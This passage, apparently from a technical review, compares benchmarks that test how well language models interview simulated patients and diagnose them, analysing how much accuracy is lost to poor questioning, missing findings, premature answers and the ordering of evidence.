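They sum up their results as an instance of Liebig's law, the principle from agriculture that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. Applied to a consultation, it means that the weaker of the two skills limits the result. If $q$ is the accuracy that the interview allows and $d$ the accuracy that the diagnostician's skill allows, the strict form of the law is

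$$A = \min(q, d)$$

Under this formula, improving the stronger skill has no effect. The averages that Liu and colleagues report fit a looser version better, in which improving either skill helps. The choice of interviewer made a difference with every diagnostician, and o1-preview did better than the other diagnosticians on the same interviews, including those Claude conducted.

The strict law could still hold within each case. A better diagnostician may not help if the flight isn't in the transcript, and a better question may not help if the model doesn't connect flights with clots. In a set of 1,000 cases, some will lack a needed finding and others will lack the right inference, so improving either questioning or inference can raise the average. To decide what to fix, a developer needs to know how many cases fall into each group, which the averages don't show.

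*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design for its benchmark, MAQuE. Each model interviews simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from every transcript, so a model can't make up for poor questions with good inference. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.4% when given only the main complaint and 85.2% when given the full patient profile.

GPT-4o was the best interviewer. GPT-5 scored 69.2% when diagnosing from its transcripts, which closed 64% of the gap (28.8 of 44.8 points) between its scores with only the complaint and with the full profile. With transcripts from HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a model trained specially for medicine, GPT-5 scored only 46.4%, closing 13% of the gap. Since GPT-5 made the diagnosis in both cases, the 22.8-point difference comes from the transcripts.

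Model size was a poor predictor of interview quality. GPT-5 reached 65.0% when it diagnosed from interviews by Qwen3-8B, but 55.5% with those by DeepSeek-V3, a model almost 80 times as large. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of questions. DeepSeek-V3 may have more medical knowledge, but it asked only about five questions per patient, too few to use that knowledge, while Qwen3-8B asked about ten.

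Gong and colleagues then reversed the design and had the models diagnose from the same set of conversations. Models that diagnosed well tended to interview well too, but models with similar diagnostic scores differed widely as interviewers, and some of the specialised medical models diagnosed well and interviewed badly. Training on medical questions and answers apparently improves inference more than it improves questioning.

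### When better inference helps more

Developers usually can't switch to another company's model and would rather know which part of their existing system to improve. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested this in psychiatry, using the same underlying model to interview and to diagnose. For each role, they compared a plain prompt with an improved version. The improved interviewer kept notes and could look up expert advice and diagnostic criteria. The improved diagnostician could also look up the criteria, and had to set out the evidence for and against each possibility before answering.

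They tried all four combinations on 53 simulated patients, and both diagnosticians worked from the same interviews. The table shows how often the system's first-ranked diagnosis was correct.

| Model | Both plain | Improved diagnostician only | Improved interviewer only | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
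| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 77.4% |

Three of the models gained as much from the improved interviewer alone as from the improved interviewer and diagnostician together. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, gained 1.9 points from the improved interviewer alone and 9.4 from the improved diagnostician alone. With both, it gained 15.1 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains.

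Each patient accounts for 1.9 points here, so Luna's gain from the interviewer alone is one patient, and the extra gain from combining the two is two patients. Mohammadi and colleagues also used these 53 cases while developing the system. These gains are too small to prove that better questions improve the diagnosis only when inference is good enough, although they are what one would expect if that were true.

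Luna's result does count against treating information gathering as the bottleneck for all models. Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off, which may be why it gained so much from a diagnostician that had to lay out its reasoning. The later GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning on, had the highest static score in *Hx2Dx*, and its score fell the most when it had to ask questions. Even within one family of models, the limiting skill may depend on the version and its settings.

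### Splitting what the exchange leaves unexplained

With GLM's transcripts, the six models in *Hx2Dx* still scored between 9.9 and 27.6 points below their static accuracy. Ravenda and colleagues infer that GLM failed to obtain some of the evidence in the files. That is almost certainly true, but it may not explain the whole difference, because a transcript also differs from the static test in form. A model might have every finding it needs and still misdiagnose the case when those findings are spread over 50 turns of questions, answers and unavailable tests.

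One more condition would separate these explanations. After a model has finished its interview, somebody rewrites the findings it obtained as a short summary, adding nothing and leaving nothing out. The same model then diagnoses from the summary. If $A_{\text{sum}}$ is its accuracy in this condition, the gathering loss splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{int}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{sum}}) + (A_{\text{sum}} - A_{\text{int}})$$

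The difference $A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{sum}}$ is the loss from missing findings. Both conditions present the case as a finished text, but the summary contains only what the model found out. The difference $A_{\text{sum}} - A_{\text{int}}$ is the loss from working with a dialogue instead of a finished text, since the findings are the same in both conditions.

In the consultation where the model asks only about heart disease, the summary would list the chest pain, the normal ECG and the normal blood test, but not the flight. The model would probably still get the diagnosis wrong, and the case would count as a loss from missing findings. If the man had mentioned the flight and the model had ignored it, the summary would include it. If the model then got the diagnosis right from the summary, that would show it had trouble using the findings when they came up in dialogue.

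GPT-6 Luna scored 83.9% on the static test and 47.4% on the interactive test. The published scores don't show how much of this 36.5-point loss comes from missing findings and how much from the dialogue. Its score from summaries of its own interviews would show this. If that score were 50%, missing findings would account for 33.9 points and the dialogue for 2.6, so its developer should work on questioning. If it were 70%, missing findings would account for 13.9 points and the dialogue for 22.6, so the developer should work on how the model uses the answers.

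The equation is true for any value of $A_{\text{sum}}$, so the accuracy of the split depends on the quality of the summary. Whoever writes the summary must not know the correct diagnosis, or they may emphasise the findings that point to it. They must keep the negative answers and leave the inference to the model. If the patient says that he came back from his sister's in Singapore last week, a summary that reports a recent thirteen-hour flight has already made an inference that the model should make. The loss from the dialogue can also be negative, if a model reasons better while asking questions than when reading the summary.

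Published cases are written by people who already know the diagnosis, so they are not neutral lists of findings. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that case texts make diagnosis markedly easier than the structured information available when the patient arrives. Ravenda and colleagues treat the static score as an upper bound on what a model could achieve by asking, but some of the apparent loss from missing findings may come from no longer having a helpful text.

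In CRAFT-MD, Johri and colleagues also had models diagnose from summaries of the finished conversations. Neither *Hx2Dx* nor the experiments by Liu, Gong and Mohammadi and their colleagues include this condition. It remains unknown how much of the loss for the models in *Hx2Dx* comes from asking and how much from inferring.

Some evidence suggests that the dialogue does cause some loss. Mohamed and colleagues had clinicians audit 200 dialogues from *MedRoundsQA*, half with a correct diagnosis and half without. In one recurring failure, the dialogue contained enough information for a diagnosis but ended without one, or with too vague an answer. Better questions would not have been the obvious remedy for this failure.

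### Replacing the history or the test results

Swapping transcripts replaces the whole interview at once, so it can't show which part of the interview mattered. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the parts separately in *DYNAMICDX*. Their test has 71 neurology cases from published reports, each with a short video of a real patient showing a visible sign such as a tremor or a drooping eyelid. A model asks all its history questions in one turn, orders all its tests in the next and then gives a diagnosis.

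Five models did this once with the video and once without it. Seeing the video raised their average accuracy from 13.8% to 30.1%. To find out why, Li, Guo and colleagues repeated only the final step, always with the video in view. They combined the history from one consultation with the test results from the other, which gave four versions of each case. The average accuracies were:

| | Test results from the consultation with video | Test results from the consultation without video |
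|---|---|---|
| History from the consultation with video | 29.3% | 17.2% |
| History from the consultation without video | 29.0% | 16.9% |

Replacing the test results caused a loss of 12.1 points, while replacing the history caused a loss of 0.3. The video helped mainly because it led the models to order more useful tests. Almost all of the gain came from the 35% of consultations in which a model with the video obtained at least one decisive result that it had missed without it. Li, Guo and colleagues call a result decisive if it supports the correct diagnosis or excludes an alternative.

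The case records lacked answers to most of the history questions. Depending on the model and the condition, 67% to 92% of the replies were "unknown", so replacing one nearly empty history with another could hardly make much difference. This does not show that history matters little in diagnosis. A patient with a full script, like those in *Hx2Dx*, might give a very different result.

Li, Guo and colleagues also invented some of the test results. A case report includes only the tests that the doctors ordered, so if no other tests returned results, the available ones would reveal the diagnosis. The researchers filled the gaps with the values they would expect for the patient's condition, mostly normal ones. When they replaced the informative invented values with neutral ones, the advantage of the video fell from 14.9 points to 10.1, so about a third of the benefit depended on invented results.

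Li, Guo and colleagues then gave the models the decisive test results instead of having them order tests. Accuracy rose from 22.5–46.5% when the models chose their own tests to 73.2–93.0%. They conclude that the bottleneck is getting the evidence, not interpreting it. The size of the increase is strong evidence that the models order the wrong tests. In a further experiment, the tests that GPT-5.6 Luna chose for each patient were no better than a fixed list of ten.

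But this condition also makes inference easier. The models received only the decisive results, without the normal or irrelevant ones that a real set of tests would contain, so they didn't have to work out which results mattered, which is part of diagnosis. A fairer comparison would mix the decisive results with the others that the model had ordered.

In about 37% of the consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, the model had obtained at least one decisive result from the tests it ordered. The share ranged from 29% to 49% across the five models. This suggests that some of the loss comes from inferring. However, each case has about four decisive results on average, so in some of these consultations the model may not have had the others.

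## Collecting more findings and collecting the right ones

The simplest way to grade a model's questions is to count the findings they bring to light. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* does this with the information coverage rate, the share of a case's listed relevant findings that the model obtained. If $E$ is the set of listed findings and $\hat E$ the set that the model obtained, the rate is

$$\text{ICR} = \frac{|\hat E \cap E|}{|E|}$$

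where the vertical bars mean the number of findings in a set. If the file on the man with chest pain lists 20 findings and a model obtains 15 of them, its coverage is 75%, even if the flight is among the five it missed. Every finding has the same weight. The lists are also less selective than the word "relevant" suggests. A language model compiles them by splitting the whole case record into separate facts, and its instructions don't tell it to leave out facts that have no bearing on the diagnosis.

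### Coverage and accuracy in EviMed

The benchmark built around this measure, EviMed, has 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources. The sources are the exam-style cases from *AgentClinic*, the skin cases from CRAFT-MD, difficult reports from leading medical journals (DiagnosisArena), published reports of rare diseases (RareArena) and hospital records (ClinicalBench). A skin case lists about 10 findings on average and a hospital record about 43. The tested model has 16 turns, and the simulated patient reveals at most two findings per answer. Any test that isn't in the file comes back as "normal".

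Ten models diagnosed the cases both this way and from the complete file. On average, they got 52.8% right with the complete file and 33.0% when they had to ask. The drop of about 20% that the paper reports is therefore in percentage points. The relative drop is about 38%. The table gives each model's average over the five sources.

| Model | Full-information score | Coverage | Interactive score |
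|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 43.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8% | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% | 49.6% | 29.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9% | 29.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 50.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 53.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1% | 46.9% | 16.9% |

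The skin cases show most clearly that a model can collect more findings and still diagnose fewer cases correctly. Qwen2.5-7B obtained 71.9% of the findings and diagnosed 20.0% of the cases correctly, while GPT-5 obtained 54.9% and diagnosed 75.0%. GPT-5 collected fewer findings partly because it stopped sooner, after an average of 6.8 turns compared with 9.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even with the complete file, Qwen2.5-7B diagnosed only 37.5% of the skin cases correctly, so no interview could have brought it close to GPT-5's accuracy.

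Across the ten models, average coverage correlates only weakly with the interactive score (about 0.25), and the correlation is slightly negative without Meditron3-8B, which scores poorly on both. The full-information score has a correlation of 0.94 with the interactive score. The models differ so much in diagnostic inference that differences in coverage are hardly visible in their interactive scores.

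Coverage matters more when two models are about equally good at inference. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on clinical data, and it scores 2 points higher than Llama with the complete file. In the interactive test, it obtains far fewer findings than Llama and gets half as many cases right. It used all 16 turns in every source, so stopping early can't explain its low coverage. But always using every turn may also mean it is failing to settle on a diagnosis, so low coverage may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5-mini is a clearer example. It is more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 with the complete file, but when it has to ask questions, it obtains fewer findings than either and is less accurate than both.

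Successful consultations on the journal reports and rare diseases also had higher coverage than failed ones. Missing findings may have caused the failures, but the difference could also arise because some cases are easier. In an easy case, a routine interview would uncover more of the file and the disease would be easier to recognise.

### Raising coverage with REFINE

A better test is to make the same model collect more findings and see whether its diagnoses improve. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* does this with a strategy called REFINE, which divides the work among four roles. A collector interviews the patient until it judges that it has enough findings. An organiser summarises them, and a reasoner proposes a diagnosis from the summary. A verifier then checks whether the findings support that diagnosis. If they don't, it identifies what is missing and sends the collector back to the patient.

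On the skin cases, REFINE raised Qwen2.5-72B's coverage from 67.5% to 80.8%, but its success rate rose only from 43.0% to 44.0%, or two more patients out of 200. The model had room to improve, because it diagnosed 59.0% of these cases when given the complete file. On the rare diseases, GPT-5-mini's coverage rose from 35.7% to 51.8% and its success rate doubled, from 15.5% to 32.0%. Its success rate on the journal reports nearly doubled, from 23.0% to 42.0%.

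These gains can't all be due to coverage, since REFINE also changes how the model reaches its diagnosis. A simpler strategy in the same experiment helps separate the two effects. It uses the same collector, organiser and reasoner but has no verifier, so the collector never goes back for more findings. The table gives averages over the five sources, with coverage first and success second.

| Model | Plain interview | Summary without verifier | REFINE |
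|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8% / 40.7% | 51.9% / 51.0% | 56.4% / 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.4% / 32.2% | 55.6% / 37.6% | 63.9% / 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% / 22.3% | 44.4% / 24.1% | 46.0% / 26.6% |

GPT-5-mini had made nearly all of its gain before the verifier was added. The extra questions prompted by the verifier raised its coverage by another 4.5 points and its success rate by half a point. For Qwen2.5-72B, an 8.3-point increase in coverage raised the success rate by 1.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B had lower coverage under REFINE than in the plain interview, but a higher success rate, for all five sources. Either it asked for fewer but better findings, or it made better use of them once they were in a summary.

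Different models can fill different roles. When Qwen2.5-7B interviewed and GPT-5-mini filled the other three roles, the pair diagnosed 58.2% of cases with 63.9% coverage, compared with 51.5% and 56.4% for GPT-5-mini in all four roles. With the roles reversed, success fell to 27.1%, about what Qwen2.5-7B achieves alone. A small model can therefore be a useful interviewer for a stronger reasoner, as in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. But much of the pair's advantage must come from GPT-5-mini's guidance on what to look for, because Qwen2.5-7B's coverage was only 46.0% when it acted as its own verifier.

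The pair's advantage also varied, from 14.5 points on the rare diseases and 9 on the journal reports to only 1 on the hospital records, where coverage had risen by almost 9 points. The number of findings collected can't explain why the same increase in coverage helped much more in some sets of cases than in others.

### What a single finding is worth

Some kinds of finding matter more than others. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed one category of information at a time from complete cases and had Llama 3.3-70B diagnose each case from what was left. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 points without the laboratory results and by 16.6 without the imaging results. Removing the symptoms lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, as did removing the physical examination.

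Expected information gain puts a number on the value of one question. It measures how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis, averaged over the answers the patient might give. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For candidate diagnoses $D_1, \dots, D_n$ with probabilities $P(D_i)$, it is

$$H(D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i)\log_2 P(D_i)$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0. *MedKGI* (2025) defines the gain from asking about a symptom $s$ as the present entropy minus the entropy expected after the answer:

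$$\text{EIG}(s) = H(D) - \left[P(s)\,H(D \mid s^+) + (1-P(s))\,H(D \mid s^-)\right]$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the patient has the symptom, $s^+$ means that he says yes, and $s^-$ means that he says no.

Suppose a model has narrowed the man's chest pain down to an embolism or a strained muscle and gives each a probability of 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose also that 80% of patients with each condition have pain that gets worse on breathing in (an invented figure). If the model asks the man whether his pain does this, either answer leaves the two diagnoses at 50% each. The entropy is still 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

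Now suppose that 90% of patients with an embolism, but only 10% of those with a strained muscle, have recently sat still for many hours. The chance of a yes is

$$P(s) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

By Bayes's theorem, a yes raises the probability of an embolism to 90%, and a no lowers it to 10%. The entropy is the same in both cases:

$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

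The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the file lists both findings, either question raises coverage by the same amount.

If the model were already 95% sure of an embolism, asking about sitting still would provide only about 0.12 bits of information, but it would count just as much toward coverage.

Wong and colleagues built MedClarify around this idea. It lists candidate diagnoses with probabilities and drafts several questions, some meant to refute the leading diagnosis and others to support less likely ones. It then asks the one with the highest expected gain. Its version of entropy treats related diseases as partly the same, so a question that separates two kinds of pneumonia has a lower expected gain than one that separates pneumonia from a clot.

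MedClarify was tested on 469 cases with the symptoms, history, examination and test results all hidden at the start. The same Llama model was 5.7 points more accurate with MedClarify than when it chose follow-up questions without MedClarify's calculation, and it asked fewer questions, 8.96 per case instead of 9.81. In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in the lower chest. Without the calculation, the model asked its ten questions mainly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked about back pain, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas. The system also updates its probabilities by Bayes's theorem after each answer, so some of the 5.7 points may come from better inference rather than better questions.

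Any such calculation depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that go into it. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) points out that a rule based on entropy can favour tests that confirm the model's leading diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is wrong. For example, a model might give a strained muscle a probability of 90%, and predict that one test will raise this to 95% and another will lower it to 50%. The first test reduces entropy and the second increases it, so the rule selects the first, although the second would do more to expose a mistake.

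That paper's remedy is to score a test by how far it should shift the probabilities in either direction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and this worked better on its datasets. If a model's probabilities were consistent, the two rules would always agree, because nobody can consistently expect every possible result to make them more confident. Disagreement between the rules is therefore a sign that the model's estimates contradict one another.

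*CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) identifies valuable findings without calculating probabilities. It runs the same case several times and matches each failed consultation with a similar successful one. It then adds one finding from the successful consultation to the evidence from the failed one, and a verifier model selects which of the two diagnoses the evidence now supports. The finding counts as decision-critical if the verifier switches from the wrong diagnosis to the right one, regardless of which is listed first in the prompt. This is close to a direct test for a discriminating finding, but it can miss findings that work only in combination because it adds them one at a time.

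Another approach is to check whether the findings obtained are enough to determine the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, call this final sufficiency and measure it on puzzles whose rules fix the answer. Suppose the answer is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model may have to ask about gills, eggs and feathers to tell all four apart, but if it asks about gills first and the animal has them, the answer must be a shark. Coverage would then be one out of three, although the model needs no more findings.

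Huang and colleagues found that models often stopped before they had enough information. They also show that final accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model gathered enough. On the questions from *MEDIQ*, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 60–70% right from the opening information alone, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it asked for anything useful. "Enough information" is harder to define in medicine, because the findings in a real case usually leave more than one diagnosis possible. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their medical puzzles from decision trees in guidelines and textbooks, where each path ends in one outcome.

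### Choosing findings before and after seeing them

Ling compared the findings a model requests with those it would pick given the complete file. The main experiment used DeepSeek V3.2 and 181 cases that this model had already diagnosed correctly from the complete file, so it had the medical knowledge to solve them.

In Foresight, the model requests facts step by step, and a program matches the words of each request against the file and returns at most one fact. In Hindsight, the same model reads the whole file without seeing the reference diagnosis and ranks the six most useful facts. After each step, a separate call to the model gives a diagnosis from the complaint and the facts available so far. That call receives a short list of facts in both conditions, so difficulty following a long dialogue can't explain the results.

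The model diagnosed 33.1% of the cases correctly after three requests, and 73.5% when given the top three Hindsight facts. In 78 cases only the Hindsight facts led to the right diagnosis, and in five only the Foresight facts did. After six steps the difference was still 34 points. Ling then continued to twelve steps in the 140 cases that had enough facts. Foresight reached 47.9% in those cases, compared with 70.0% for the top three Hindsight facts.

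One patient is a 22-year-old man whose ring finger has been painful and swollen for two days. The model's first three requests returned two facts, that the swelling was getting worse and that the last joint of the finger was tender. From those, the model diagnosed an infected joint. The two facts it ranked highest in Hindsight were that the finger had caught in another player's jersey and that the man couldn't bend the last joint. From those, it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon.

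#### Requests that bring nothing new

Some of the difference arises because requests often fail to produce a new fact. With six requests per case, 58.7% of requests yielded a new fact, 25.3% returned one that the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the file. Three requests therefore produced only 2.09 facts on average. The share that yielded a new fact fell from 91% of first requests to 41% of sixth requests.

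The simulator causes part of this. Its matching program relies largely on shared words. When the model asked for a blood count and markers of inflammation in the finger case, the simulator returned the man's blood pressure, which Ling counts as a new fact.

To check whether free wording was the problem, Ling had the model choose from a fixed menu of 103 things to ask about, with the results hidden. In the 120 cases of this test, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, against 75.0% in Hindsight. This doesn't fully rule out a problem with wording, because the chosen items went through the same matching program. The model also repeated itself more with the menu and got fewer facts, 2.19 by the sixth request against 3.43 without it. Even so, its accuracy at that point was slightly higher with the menu, at 42.5% against 38.3%. That difference is only five patients,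 and it reversed when the interviews continued to twelve requests in the larger set of 140.

The model was also poor at recovering from a wasted request. Its next request brought something new in 43% of cases after a repeated fact, and in 34% after a request that matched nothing. After a repeated fact, it did better when it moved to another category, for example from history to laboratory tests, but after a request that matched nothing, it did better when it asked again in the same category. These are associations, and the requests it followed up may have differed in other ways.

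#### The same number of facts

To remove the effect of wasted requests, Ling gave the Hindsight condition only as many facts as Foresight had obtained in each case. If three requests had produced two facts, the model diagnosed from the top two Hindsight facts. Its accuracy was then 63.0%, compared with 33.1% in Foresight. Matching the number of facts narrowed the gap between the two conditions from about 40 points to about 30. The gap was almost as large after six requests, at 70.7% against 42.0%.

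Most of the gap therefore comes from which facts the model had. After three requests, it had obtained an average of only 16% of the top three Hindsight facts. In 64.6% of the cases, it still had not found the top-ranked fact after six requests, although adding that fact later corrected only some of the wrong diagnoses. Human reviewers checked 100 cases and agreed with the model's choice of top-ranked fact in 89% of their reviews, which suggests the ranking is reasonable.

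#### The order of the facts

For 100 of the cases, Ling also changed the order in which the facts arrived. The score is the average accuracy over the first six steps, so a model scores higher if it reaches the correct diagnosis early.

| Facts | Order | Average accuracy over six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | as obtained | 34.3% |
| Foresight | reranked by usefulness | 43.7% |
| Hindsight | least useful first | 44.3% |
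| Hindsight | most useful first | 70.3% |

Putting the Foresight facts in a better order raised the score by 9 points, and replacing them with the Hindsight facts raised it by another 27. Reversing the order of the Hindsight facts lowered it by 26 points. The score includes the early steps, when the model has only the less useful facts if the order is reversed, so the drop doesn't mean that the model reads the same six facts differently when their order changes. The experiment mainly measures the effect of finding the key facts late, which matters most when a turn limit or an impatient patient cuts the interview short.

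Huang and colleagues report a stronger effect. In their problems based on clinical decision trees, asking questions in the wrong order made the model's final answer less accurate, even when the model eventually obtained all the information it needed.

### Why Hindsight is not a target

No model could follow the Hindsight condition as a policy, because the facts are chosen after their values are known. A fact can rank first because it turned out to be positive, which nobody could have known before asking about it.

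Suppose again that two diagnoses stand at 50% each, and that a test is positive in 5% of patients with the first and never in patients with the second. Before the result is known, the test has an expected gain of about 0.025 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the question about sitting still, so a sensible model would ask the question first. But in the few patients who test positive, the result settles the diagnosis and gains a full bit. Hindsight would then rank the test highest, and the model would appear to have missed the best fact even though it had made the better choice.

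One of Ling's cases contains both an unavoidable and an avoidable miss. A 50-year-old man has had a cough for two months, and the reference diagnosis is Valley fever, a fungal infection found in the deserts of the American Southwest. The top-ranked Hindsight fact is a tissue sample that shows the fungus, but no doctor would begin with a biopsy for a cough. The second-ranked fact is that he had been hiking near Phoenix, which a question about travel could have revealed in the first minute.

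Hindsight also has the advantage that the model reads the complete file before it ranks the facts. Because it can solve all these cases from the complete file, it may well recognise the disease first and then pick the facts that point to it, even though Ling withholds the reference diagnosis. Choosing only solvable cases also makes the gap larger than it would be in an ordinary set, because it removes the cases in which no choice of facts would have helped.

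The gap was smaller when Ling repeated the comparison with four models on 59 shared cases. After three steps it was 23.7 points for GLM 5.2, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 18.6 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini's gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap was half its size in the main experiment, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size of 40 points.

Ling also reran 200 cases from EviMed with DeepSeek V3.2, and this run gives a better idea of how much a realistic policy could recover.

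| Method | Coverage after 3 turns | Accuracy after 3 turns | Coverage after 16 turns | Accuracy after 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interview | 16.0% | 16.0% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Menu | 23.2% | 19.0% | 32.6% | 35.0% |
| REFINE | 16.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 38.0% |
| Hindsight | 18.9% | 36.0% | 73.3% | 53.0% |

After three turns, Hindsight had lower coverage than the menu but almost twice its accuracy. Coverage was no better a guide to accuracy among the methods that a model could use in practice. By the end, the menu had raised coverage by 4.3 points and accuracy by 11.5 points over the plain interview. REFINE gained a further 13.6 points of coverage but only 3 more points of accuracy, a difference of six patients.

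REFINE nevertheless closed about half of the 29.5-point gap between the plain interview and Hindsight without access to any answers in advance. So at least some of that gap is avoidable, although part of REFINE's gain may again come from how it reaches a diagnosis. Neither the rerun nor the main experiment includes doctors working under the same rules, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap a good interviewer could close.

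## Why findings already obtained can fail to change the diagnosis

Suppose the man with chest pain does mention his flight, but only on the twelfth turn. The model may already have given its diagnosis. If it hasn't, it may attribute the pain to a muscle he strained lifting his suitcase, which makes the flight fit the diagnosis it already favoured. Clinicians call this anchoring, giving too much weight to a first impression. The remark may also have no effect because it comes in the middle of a long dialogue, or the model may answer "possibly a clot, possibly a strain" and never name one disease. In all these cases the model has the finding it needs, so a better question about travel would not help.

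### Answering before the evidence is in

A test can separate how well a model uses findings from how well it asks for them by fixing what the model learns and when. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, did this with MedEVM, a test of 1,050 cases from published reports. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses and then receives one finding per turn, about 26 in all, in the order of the original report. After each finding, it either waits or gives a final diagnosis, which ends the case. It can't request findings.

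Each case has a sufficiency point, the first turn at which the findings rule out every candidate except the correct one. If $C(t)$ is the set of candidates still compatible with the first $t$ findings, and $y^*$ is the correct diagnosis, the sufficiency point is

$$t^* = \min\{t : C(t) = \{y^*\}\}$$

A diagnosis made before $t^*$ counts as early even if it is correct. Limiting the candidates to ten makes it possible to define $t^*$ for a medical case.

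Three language models independently marked the sufficiency point in each case, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. A fourth model then checked the result. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% of them accurately annotated. Requiring agreement probably favours cases in which one clear-cut finding settles the diagnosis. The sufficiency point also comes late, at the 21st finding on average, and a doctor would often have a working diagnosis before then. An early answer in MedEVM is therefore not always a clinical mistake.

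The table shows how often each model answered early and what share of its answers were correct. Seven of the nine models were tried in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Early, reasoning off | Early, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
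| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8% | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | – | – | – |

The low rates for DeepSeek and the two Kimi models with reasoning off make these models look better than they are, because in 31% to 37% of cases they never gave a diagnosis, even after the last finding. MedEVM also counts those cases as failures.

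With reasoning on, nearly every answer was early. The four Qwen3 models were right 11% to 17% of the time, and guessing among the ten candidates would be right 10% of the time, so they must have answered on very little useful evidence. Even if answers up to two turns early count as on time, to allow for small errors in the sufficiency points, between 85.5% and 98.4% are still early. But six of the seven models belong to the Qwen family, and all seven worked under the same instructions, so reasoning may not have this effect in general. In *Hx2Dx*, where GPT-6 Luna could ask its own questions, it also had reasoning on and used nearly all of its 50 turns.

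The models were confident even when they made these errors. Feng and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned to each candidate. For the six Qwen models with reasoning on, the leading candidate was ahead of the next by more than 99 percentage points on average, although at most 38% of their answers were correct. A rule that lets a model answer once it is confident would hardly have delayed these models.

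Many of the early errors were not due to a lack of medical knowledge. Given all the findings up to the sufficiency point in a new conversation, without their earlier answer, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of the cases they had answered early and wrongly.

To measure how much early answers lowered accuracy, Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered early and blocked any diagnosis until the sufficiency point. Accuracy on these cases rose by between 29.6 and 48.4 points, depending on the model. The gain over all 1,050 cases also depended on how often the model had answered early. It was largest for Qwen3-8B, which answered early in 1,041 cases and gained 44.9 points, and smallest for Kimi K2.5, which did so in 166 and gained 5.3.

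The models had more findings to work with, so some improvement was to be expected. The experiment also removed each blocked diagnosis from the conversation, so the model had no early answer of its own to anchor on. A model that had told the patient on turn 5 that he had a strained muscle might gain less from waiting. No working system could apply this rule, because it requires knowing the sufficiency point in advance.

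### The same findings in another order

Feng and colleagues next shuffled the findings before the sufficiency point and left the rest in place. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. An outcome counts as changed if the model names a different disease or gives a diagnosis in only one of the two runs.

Most of this is probably another effect of answering early. Under Bayes's theorem, order is irrelevant only once the model has seen all the findings, and a model that answers on turn 8 may have seen a different set of eight after the shuffle. When a model reached the sufficiency point in both orders, and so had the same findings, the outcomes differed in only 3.6% to 20.6% of comparisons.

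The models' answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Assigning different letters to the ten candidate diagnoses, while keeping the findings in their original order, changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. The range of 29.0% to 52.9% therefore overstates how much order alone affects a model that has read all the findings.

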